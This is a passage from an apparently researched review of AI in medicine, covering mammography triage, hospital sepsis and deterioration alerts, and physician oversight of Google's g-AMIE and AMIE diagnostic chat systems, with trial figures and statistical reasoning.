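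A study in Aberdeen found a similar dependence on staffing. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI in the background on 10,889 women's scans. When the AI suggested a recall and the two human readers had not, additional reviewers checked the scan. They reviewed 1,345 scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Most of these reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and the most common reason for dismissing the AI's suggestion was that nothing notable had changed since the previous mammogram.

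The researchers then simulated combining these extra reviews with a system where the AI replaces the second reader whenever it and the first reader agree that a scan is normal. The number of human readings would fall by 31% if one person did each extra review, 25% with two people and 19% with three. A service that sends every disagreement to a large meeting would therefore lose much of the reduction in work.

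AI triage doesn't have to increase recalls. De Vries and colleagues cite figures from a Danish region that uses AI routinely, where recalls fell by 20.5% and reading work fell by about a third. A programme whose main aim is to reduce unnecessary recalls can choose a stricter threshold, but it will then find fewer additional cancers.

### When the scans change

A threshold that works at first may not keep working. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found this when they connected Google's AI to two NHS screening services in London. The AI assessed 9,266 women's scans without affecting their care. They had set the thresholds using scans from around 2016, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's.

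| | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate at the original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Recall rate after the change | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds. That brought the first service to its target but left the second well above it.

The AI still ranked scans showing cancer above normal ones as well as it had in the older data, but its scores had shifted, so the old cut-off flagged too many healthy women. One likely cause was a newer model of scanner. Even in the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on that model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective.

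Too many recalls are easy to notice, but a shift toward lower scores would be more dangerous. The AI would label more women with cancer as low risk, and in an arrangement like AITIC's, no radiologist would see their scans. Staff could watch for a sudden rise in the share of low-risk scores, but they couldn't confirm the harm quickly, because the whole London deployment included only 73 cancers found at screening and interval cancers take years to appear. Kelly and colleagues recommend introducing AI in phases, setting thresholds on local data and monitoring continuously afterwards.

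Services may struggle to follow that advice. In Aberdeen, the AI's vendor recommended recalibrating it before the study began, but the team lacked the time and the approvals. The AI then flagged 14.6% of scans, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site.

### Why other fields may get different results

In European breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, so MASAI could remove one of them from most scans and still have a person look at every one. In US breast screening, and in most other kinds of imaging everywhere, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so the same change would leave no human reader. A hospital that wants to reduce reading in those settings has to rely on evidence like AITIC's, which is much more limited.

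The task is also unusually uniform, because nearly every woman has the same four images and the only question is whether to recall her for possible breast cancer. The AI can clear more than half of the scans because almost all of them are normal. By contrast, a chest X-ray from an emergency department may show any of dozens of conditions in someone who is already ill, and a low score for one condition doesn't rule out the others. Even in screening, the AI can't handle every case. In the London studies, about 9% of women had their scans sent back to two human readers, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images.

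Mistakes are easier to contain in screening. The women have no urgent illness, so a doubtful scan can wait for a consensus meeting. Cancer registries later show which cancers the readers missed, so MASAI's researchers could count the misses, which few other services could have done.

Results can differ between types of mammogram. In AITIC, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women on ordinary digital mammograms and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. Allegretto reports that it saved slightly more work on tomosynthesis, but detection and recalls stayed about the same.

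## When do clinicians act on alerts in hospital?

When the PRAIM software issued an alert, a radiologist already had the woman's scan on the screen. But alerts on a hospital ward often concern a patient nobody is looking at, and they reach staff who are busy with someone else. Most ward alerts are meant to detect either sepsis or general deterioration, a decline that can end in intensive care, cardiac arrest or death.

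An alert helps a patient only if five things happen in turn, and each can fail:

1. The patient's risk score crosses a threshold. This depends on data arriving in time. The current version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and had no blood count yet, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.
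2. The alert reaches someone who can act on it. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which alerts went to the nurse manager, and neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care changed. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, they went to a rapid response team instead. Intensive care took 17.8% of those patients, compared with 18.2% when the alerts stayed hidden.
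3. The recipient acknowledges it. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary.
4. Someone examines the patient and judges whether the alert is right. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study in which this review was optional, staff reassessed or treated 48% of the patients with an alert within 24 hours.
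5. The patient gets a treatment that helps. For Adam Hart's patient in Henderson, the standard fluids could have done harm even if the alert was right.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate alert is usually wrong when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It goes off for 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and for 98 (10%) of the 980 without it. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16 (14%) are true.

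This share is the alert's positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

It is low here because the 10% error rate applies to a group 49 times as large as the group with sepsis. The hospital can raise the threshold, or use the alert where sepsis is more common:

| Share with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
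|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2%, higher threshold | 60% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

In this example, the higher threshold halves the false alerts, but four more patients with sepsis go unflagged and most alerts are still false. A tenfold rise in prevalence raises accuracy far more, though few wards have that many patients with sepsis.

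### The Epic Sepsis Model

The first large independent test of a widely used sepsis alert gave worse results than this example. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic hospital. The first version of Epic's model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). The 843 cases it caught made up about 12% of the stays with an alert.

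Doctors were already treating most of the patients the model correctly flagged. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported much better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified it from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

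Part of the problem was that the model used clinicians' own actions, such as antibiotic orders, to predict sepsis, so its alerts would tend to come after a clinician already suspected it. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it could use all the data, but in only 53% when limited to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

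Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
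| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was better at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7–14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis. But a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's cut-off. Michigan was already missing 40% of cases, and would have missed more if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37.

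The last row is much worse than the one above it because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Most of those crossings are not followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

The true figures may be lower still. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, which would help make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no rise in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived.

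### Alert fatigue and justified overrides

Staff who receive frequent alerts, most of them false, tend to respond to fewer of them and may stop responding to true alerts as well. This alert fatigue probably contributed to the 13% acknowledgement rate, along with workload and the model's poor performance.

However, a high override rate is not by itself evidence of fatigue. In the example of 1,000 patients, a clinician who assessed everyone perfectly would override 98 of the 114 alerts, or 86%. At the four health systems, between 74% and 87% of the patients whom Epic's new model flagged did not have sepsis. With alerts like these, a hospital could only reduce its override rate to 50% if its staff treated some patients for sepsis who didn't have it.

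Overriding an alert after examining the patient is very different from ignoring it. In the example, a patient with an alert has a 14% chance of sepsis, compared with about 0.5% for a patient without one. A 14% chance is too low to justify treating every patient with an alert but high enough to justify examining them. If each check took five minutes, staff would spend nine and a half hours on the 114 alerts, or about 36 minutes per case of sepsis. At the rate in Wong's 2021 study, which was one late-treated patient for every 38 alerts, they would spend more than three hours per patient whose care the alert could have sped up.

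To judge overrides, a hospital has to record whether anyone assessed the patient and what the eventual diagnosis was. Clinicians' attitudes and experience affect overrides in other settings and may do so here, but an alert's false positive rate alone can account for most overrides.

### Prompt confirmation and lower mortality

Johns Hopkins researchers designed their alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), to produce fewer false alarms. It allowed for other illnesses that can look like sepsis and, at staff's request, waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians who used TREWS, reports that it issued 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Staff entered an assessment for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. The 38% is based on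 the clinicians' own judgement, so it isn't directly comparable with Epic's figures.

The TREWS researchers then studied whether responding quickly to alerts saved lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the system monitored 590,736 patients and that the researchers analysed the 6,877 with sepsis who had an alert before receiving antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital, even after the researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were.

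The study did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late confirmation, although the commentary quoted above calls it a trial. Clinicians responded when they could and when they found an alert convincing. Obvious sepsis may be easier to confirm and easier to treat. If a patient died an hour after the alert, clinicians also had less time to confirm it.

Staffing could produce the same pattern. Suppose 500 patients with sepsis are on well-staffed wards, where 10% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly. Another 500 are on overstretched wards, where 20% die and staff confirm 40% promptly. Even if confirming an alert has no effect on survival, 13.3% of the patients with prompt confirmation will die, compared with 17.5% of the other patients. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove this gap, because it comes from differences in staffing between the wards.

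The Korean cardiac arrest study has the same weakness, because staff chose which patients to reassess or treat after an alert. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of the patients they reassessed or treated (roughly 15 arrests) and 2.07% of those they did not (roughly 31).

### CONCERN: an alert built on nurses' records

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising who gets the alert, then comparing everyone in both groups, whether or not staff responded. A team led from Columbia University did this with CONCERN, an early-warning system built on nursing records, in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

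Nurses often notice that something is wrong before a patient's vital signs change much, and they start to check that patient more often, which leaves more entries in the record. The AI system CONCERN uses the frequency and timing of these checks to calculate a risk score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Liu explains in a JournalFeed summary that the care team sees the score as green, yellow or red. A doctor who hasn't spoken to the nurse can therefore see that the nurse may be worried.

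The trial randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in units with usual care, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* gives the other main results:

- the risk of death was 35.6% lower
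- hospital stays were 11.2% shorter
- the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower
- unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely.

Unplanned transfers rose, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists them among the harms that the system was meant to reduce. Since deaths fell, the most likely explanation is that staff recognised deterioration sooner and moved patients while intensive care could still help them. If so, the benefit depends on having beds available, and a hospital with a full intensive care unit might see much less of it.

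This trial is the strongest evidence that a ward alert can save lives, because the groups were randomized and staff can't misjudge whether a patient died. But it doesn't show which responses to a yellow or red score made the difference. The effect is also surprisingly large for this field. A 2021 Cochrane review, cited in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, found that early-warning and rapid-response systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of reviews, still found limited and inconsistent evidence of benefit. Most of the systems in that overview score vital signs, which may be less informative than a nurse's concern, but a second trial by another team would be reassuring.

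### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The largest recent sepsis trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule rather than machine learning. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, studied 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert went off when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It ran silently on every ward at first, then the wards switched to visible alerts in random order.

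Visible alerts went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the system required both the nurse and a physician to acknowledge them, according to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. Critical Care Reviews reports what happened to the patients who triggered one:

| | Visible alert | Silent alert |
|---|---|---|
| A physician acknowledged it | 72.3% | 12.7% |
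| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Some silent alerts were recorded as acknowledged, probably because patients moved between wards and wards switched from silent to visible alerts during the trial. Physicians acknowledged nearly three-quarters of visible alerts, but compared with silent alerts, only about four more patients in 100 had a prompt lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) and about eight more had prompt fluids. Many physicians may have looked at the patient and sensibly decided that nothing was needed. A hospital that tracked only acknowledgements couldn't tell whether physicians had done this or had clicked the alert away out of habit.

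The estimated effect on deaths depends on whether the analysis adjusts for ward and time period. Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients in the visible-alert group died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% in the silent group. After adjustment, the risk was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). There was good reason to adjust, because visible alerts came later in the trial, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in that group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the silent group. But because the benefit appears only after adjustment, it is less convincing than the one in CONCERN.

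Visible alerts may also have caused harm. After adjustment, new infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotics, were more common with visible alerts, as were new dialysis and emergency calls for cardiac arrest. Infections with drug-resistant bacteria were less common. When most alerts are false, many people get extra treatment that can't help them, so even modest side effects matter.

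*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises two smaller emergency department trials that measured how quickly patients received antibiotics. In a US trial of 598 patients with sepsis, a flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks (median 24.1 versus 22.5). In a Thai trial, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell by only four minutes. The US hospital had more room to reduce its delay, and its alert also reached a pharmacist who could prepare the drug.

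In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, three Korean hospitals introduced an AI alert for cardiac arrest at different times, and cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and hospital deaths by 15%. The timing was not random, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. In *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a trial that will introduce such an alert in random order. Their team includes staff of VUNO, a medical AI company.

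### What clinicians ask for

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (October 2026), the acute care survey that found less trust in AI for sicker patients, also covered what would make clinicians trust it more. Of the 57 respondents, 79% said that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Among features that matter for adoption, 91% rated not disrupting their work highly, and 88% did the same for good patient outcomes.

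The survey respondents' doubts about AI's reliability may be well founded. They all worked for Emory Healthcare, one of the four systems in the Epic study, where three-quarters of the patients flagged for sepsis did not have it. But the survey asked about AI in general, and only 22 respondents said they had used it in their clinical work.

In interviews, 11 clinicians compared mock alerts about the choice of intravenous fluid. Ten preferred a version that let them opt in to the recommendation over one that made them opt out, and eight preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. Each pair differed in several ways, so it is unclear which feature led to their preference.

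None of the trials above tested whether these preferences help patients. SCREEN's rule was very easy to understand, but its results were still mixed. Explanations might persuade more clinicians to respond, but when most alerts are false, that could lead to more unnecessary treatment. In other experiments, explanations have seldom helped clinicians reject wrong advice. An opt-in design might reduce fatigue, or it might cause busy staff to miss the few true alerts. A hospital could test these designs by randomly assigning them to wards and comparing deaths, treatment delays and unnecessary antibiotic use.

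Clinicians' stated preferences differ on one point from what has worked in trials. The researchers took five of the interviewees, all physicians or advanced practice providers, through a case of septic shock. These clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine early steps, such as the first fluids and antibiotics, and more open to it for complicated decisions later on. Yet the two emergency department alerts got the first antibiotics to patients sooner. A clinician who knows which drug to give for sepsis may still benefit from a reminder that a patient might have it.

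## What does a clinician need in order to sign off on a patient whom an AI has interviewed?

When an AI has interviewed a patient and drafted a plan, the clinician may approve the plan without ever speaking to the patient, whereas an alert sends the clinician to the bedside. Whether that approval is safe depends on what the AI asked, what it wrote down, and whether the clinician can spot what is wrong or missing.

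### How g-AMIE divides the work

Google designed a system called g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer", for this kind of asynchronous oversight. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text chat. It takes a general history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to narrow the list.
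2. A second AI component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. When one patient asked about cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.
3. The AI summarises what it has heard and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
4. A third component writes a structured note and a draft message that tells the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.
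5. A physician reads both, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The note follows the SOAP format, which doctors already use. It has a subjective section for what the patient reports, an objective section for measurements and test results, an assessment that gives the likely diagnosis and alternatives, and a plan. The ten outpatient physicians who helped design the review screen all preferred SOAP notes, and they also wanted to read the whole conversation and edit any part of the note. The final screen therefore shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right.

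Coverage is zero in this design because the AI makes no final decisions. The physician sees a complete proposed answer and has to decide whether to change it. This is very different from deciding a deferred case in the respiratory experiment, where the AI withheld its answer.

### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and with a primary care physician with only a few years' experience. The clinicians also had to withhold individual advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and a third group of physicians rated the outcome.

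| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First diagnosis correct (graded by an AI) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Edits failed to improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
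| Overall quality after review was poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

The reviewers' acceptance rate is weak evidence of the quality of the work, since a reviewer could reach 100% by sending every message unread. The reviewers accepted 56 of 60 messages from g-AMIE and also 56 of 60 from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose first diagnosis was right much less often. Editing did little to close this gap, improving the diagnosis in only 10 of that group's 60 scenarios.

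The independent raters judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in 50% of the g-AMIE scenarios. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there was not enough information. They judged decisions about the clinicians' interviews appropriate less often, at 40.0% and 28.3% for the two clinician groups.

### What the reviewers' edits changed

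For g-AMIE's cases, the reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20, so the apparent harm could be chance. The reviewers also had many more chances to worsen a diagnosis than to improve one, because the right diagnosis was already first on g-AMIE's list in about 49 scenarios and somewhere on the list in about 55.

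The trial is therefore a poor test of whether a physician would catch a dangerous error. To test that, researchers would have to plant known errors in the notes and count how many the reviewers found. The trial does show that physicians who change a usually correct draft risk making it worse, and that their sign-off does not guarantee an improvement.

Reviewers corrected some kinds of error more reliably than others. g-AMIE's notes contained made-up or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 14.3% and 21% for the two groups of clinicians. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected details like these. Reviewers can check such details against the transcript, but they can't use it to settle which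 diagnosis is right.

The transcript also lacks answers to questions the AI didn't ask. g-AMIE covered about two-thirds of the ten warning signs listed for each scenario. Not every omission is a mistake, since a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten either. But when an omission matters, the reviewer has to notice it without an on-screen prompt, and can then only ask for a follow-up.

The reviewers found clinically significant reasons to edit the plan in half of g-AMIE's notes, more than for any other section. They often added tests or moved the patient to a more urgent level of care. Their edits improved the follow-up arrangements but generally worsened g-AMIE's choice of tests, which had been one of its strengths. On this evidence, a reviewer's time may be better spent on urgency and follow-up than on rewriting a well-supported diagnosis.

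Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. In 4 of 60 cases, the reviewer didn't send the message to the patient. If those 4 patients then had a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. Typed consultations are slow, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. The saving is also weak evidence of how long adequate review would take, since raters thought half of the decisions made in that time were inappropriate.

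Seven of the reviewers described the work in interviews. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes, and many edits only shortened them. The reviewers asked for bullet points instead of a long paragraph of history, and for the screen to show whether the patient was in an emergency department or a clinic. They also wanted more choices than "send" and "follow up", such as phoning the patient, booking a test or calling an ambulance.

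### Was the format to blame?

Vedadi and colleagues reply that the clinicians had no specific training for an unfamiliar job, and that the results are probably a lower bound on what such a system could achieve. The clinicians' unfamiliarity with the job is a good reason not to conclude that g-AMIE interviews patients better than doctors do. Physicians learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they take a history, but the trial made them type their questions and withhold their conclusions.

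It is a weaker defence of the review step. The reviewers had a median of 12 years' experience and had all supervised other clinicians. They also had no patients waiting, which should have made it easier to be thorough. Training might help, but nobody in the trial received it, so its effect is unknown.

The ratings may explain part of the problem. The scenarios did not specify a real clinic, so reviewers and raters may have had different ideas about which tests were available or how much detail a patient needs. Some of the "inappropriate" decisions could be ordinary disagreements between doctors. A service would still need to find out how many were, because a disagreement about whether someone should go to hospital can cause harm, unlike one about wording.

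### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center then tried a related system with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited people who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred of them chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. This version was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their clinician.

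A supervising physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and spoke to the patient afterwards. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI, AMIE, was causing serious distress or saying things that could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 chats was stopped. Supervisors interjected three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

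The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary, but not AMIE's plan for managing the problem. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the material. For the other 44, they gave these answers:

| Clinician's view | Share of 44 visits |
|---|---|
| The material helped them prepare | 75% |
| They trusted the information | 64% |
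| It probably or definitely changed what they did | 57% |
| It was somewhat harmful | 2% (one visit) |

These answers cover fewer than half of the visits, and clinicians who liked the summaries may have been more likely to read them and respond. The survey also did not show whether the changes in behaviour were improvements.

In interviews, ten clinicians said the summaries let them spend the visit checking information instead of gathering it. They compared AMIE's work to that of a third-year medical student, whose findings a doctor would normally confirm with the patient. Some disliked receiving the material outside their usual preparation time because they had to review the same patient twice. The physicians who supervised the chats warned that clinicians could rely too much on the summaries or fixate on AMIE's first idea.

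AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. The real accuracy could be somewhat lower. Reviewers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, and in 52 of 98 cases it was based on a clinician's judgement, without a confirming test. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list, which could have influenced their diagnoses.

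Other physicians, who did not know which plans were AMIE's, rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. By contrast, in simulated care over several visits, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* found no domain in which physicians outperformed AMIE. The Boston clinicians had an advantage over AMIE because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's transcript. A clinician who signs off from a transcript alone cannot examine the patient and may not have the record.

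### What 100 chats can't show

*The Lancet* has since published a peer-reviewed version of the study, as Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. It covers 98 patients because two of the original 100 missed their appointments. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that one chat contained a hallucination and that clinical information was added in five. A doctor rated another chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added something in up to six chats.

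Seeing no safety stops in 100 chats doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of problems. If 3% of chats needed a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A study of this size would miss a problem that affects one chat in 1,000 about nine times out of ten. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a case.

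Stops also capture only the dangers that a supervisor can recognise during the conversation, so they could miss harm that appears weeks later in a patient whom AMIE falsely reassured. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had already judged to need emergency care, so it couldn't test whether AMIE sends such people to the right place. Even so, two of the 114 people who started a chat turned out to have an excluded problem that did not match the reason recorded for their visit.

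The AMIE study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Its researchers conclude that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without a doctor watching every chat. Watching every chat uses more physician time than it saves, so a clinic that adopted AMIE to reduce workload would have to drop the supervision that researchers used when they tested it.

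### Lessons from handovers between clinicians

Hospitals face a similar problem whenever one doctor takes over from another at the end of a shift. The best-known remedy is I-PASS, a programme that gives every handover the same five parts. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied it among trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about as long as before.

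The table compares the five parts with what g-AMIE's reviewers received.

| Part of I-PASS | What it tells the next doctor | Nearest equivalent in g-AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | No separate field |
| Patient summary | What has happened and the current assessment | First three sections of the note, plus the transcript |
| Action list | What still needs doing | Plan |
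| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong, and what to do if it does | No separate field |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | None |

Two of the gaps, the patient's urgency and the signs of worsening, match what physicians had to add. g-AMIE's reviewers often raised the level of care, and in one case added safety advice to the message to the patient. In Boston, a supervisor had to explain when a patient should seek emergency care. Requiring the note to state both items would at least make the reviewer consider them.

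The last part is harder to reproduce. When doctors repeat a handover aloud, the person who examined the patient can correct a misunderstanding immediately. g-AMIE checks its summary with the patient, which may catch errors in the history, but nobody checks whether the reviewer has understood the case. A system could ask the reviewer to state the main problem and its urgency before sending the message, or let the reviewer ask the patient further questions through the AI.

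None of this shows that the same contents would reduce errors when an AI hands over the case. Starmer and colleagues compared hospitals before and after a programme that included training, observation and feedback as well as the five parts, so they couldn't tell which mattered. Vedadi and colleagues had raters score each section of g-AMIE's notes for completeness, accuracy and readability, but did not compare reviewers who had a given section or the transcript with reviewers who lacked it. The Boston study tested a transcript and summary together, without a comparison. A trial could test the contents by randomly assigning reviewers to different versions of the note, with some known errors in each.

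### Services already in use

Companies and health services use several forms of oversight and haven't settled which is safest. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the telehealth company K Health has a chatbot interview patients, and clinicians then read the transcript and deal with the patient themselves. A physician must review prescriptions. At Alan, a French health company, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. In India, a chatbot called ASHABot answers community health workers' questions and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

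The designs differ in how much can go wrong before a clinician reviews the exchange. Mo's doctors can correct a bad reply within minutes, but the service can't handle more patients than its doctors can follow. K Health's clinicians see the whole interview later, which gives them more context, but the patient may already have read something misleading. With ASHABot, a midwife may never see a wrong answer that the system gives confidently.

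Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians also rarely had to intervene in real-world studies of Mo and of Therabot, a mental health chatbot. A low intervention rate, like the acceptance rate in the g-AMIE trial, could mean that the AI made few mistakes or that the clinicians missed them.

The published figures on Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah, which measure the AI's coverage and its agreement with doctors, also don't show how many unsafe renewals the reviewing physicians stopped or how many they approved. Physicians review the early requests before any renewal goes out, and Doctronic could publish what they changed and why. A count of later side effects and emergency visits would help show what the physicians missed.

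### Who answers for the decision?

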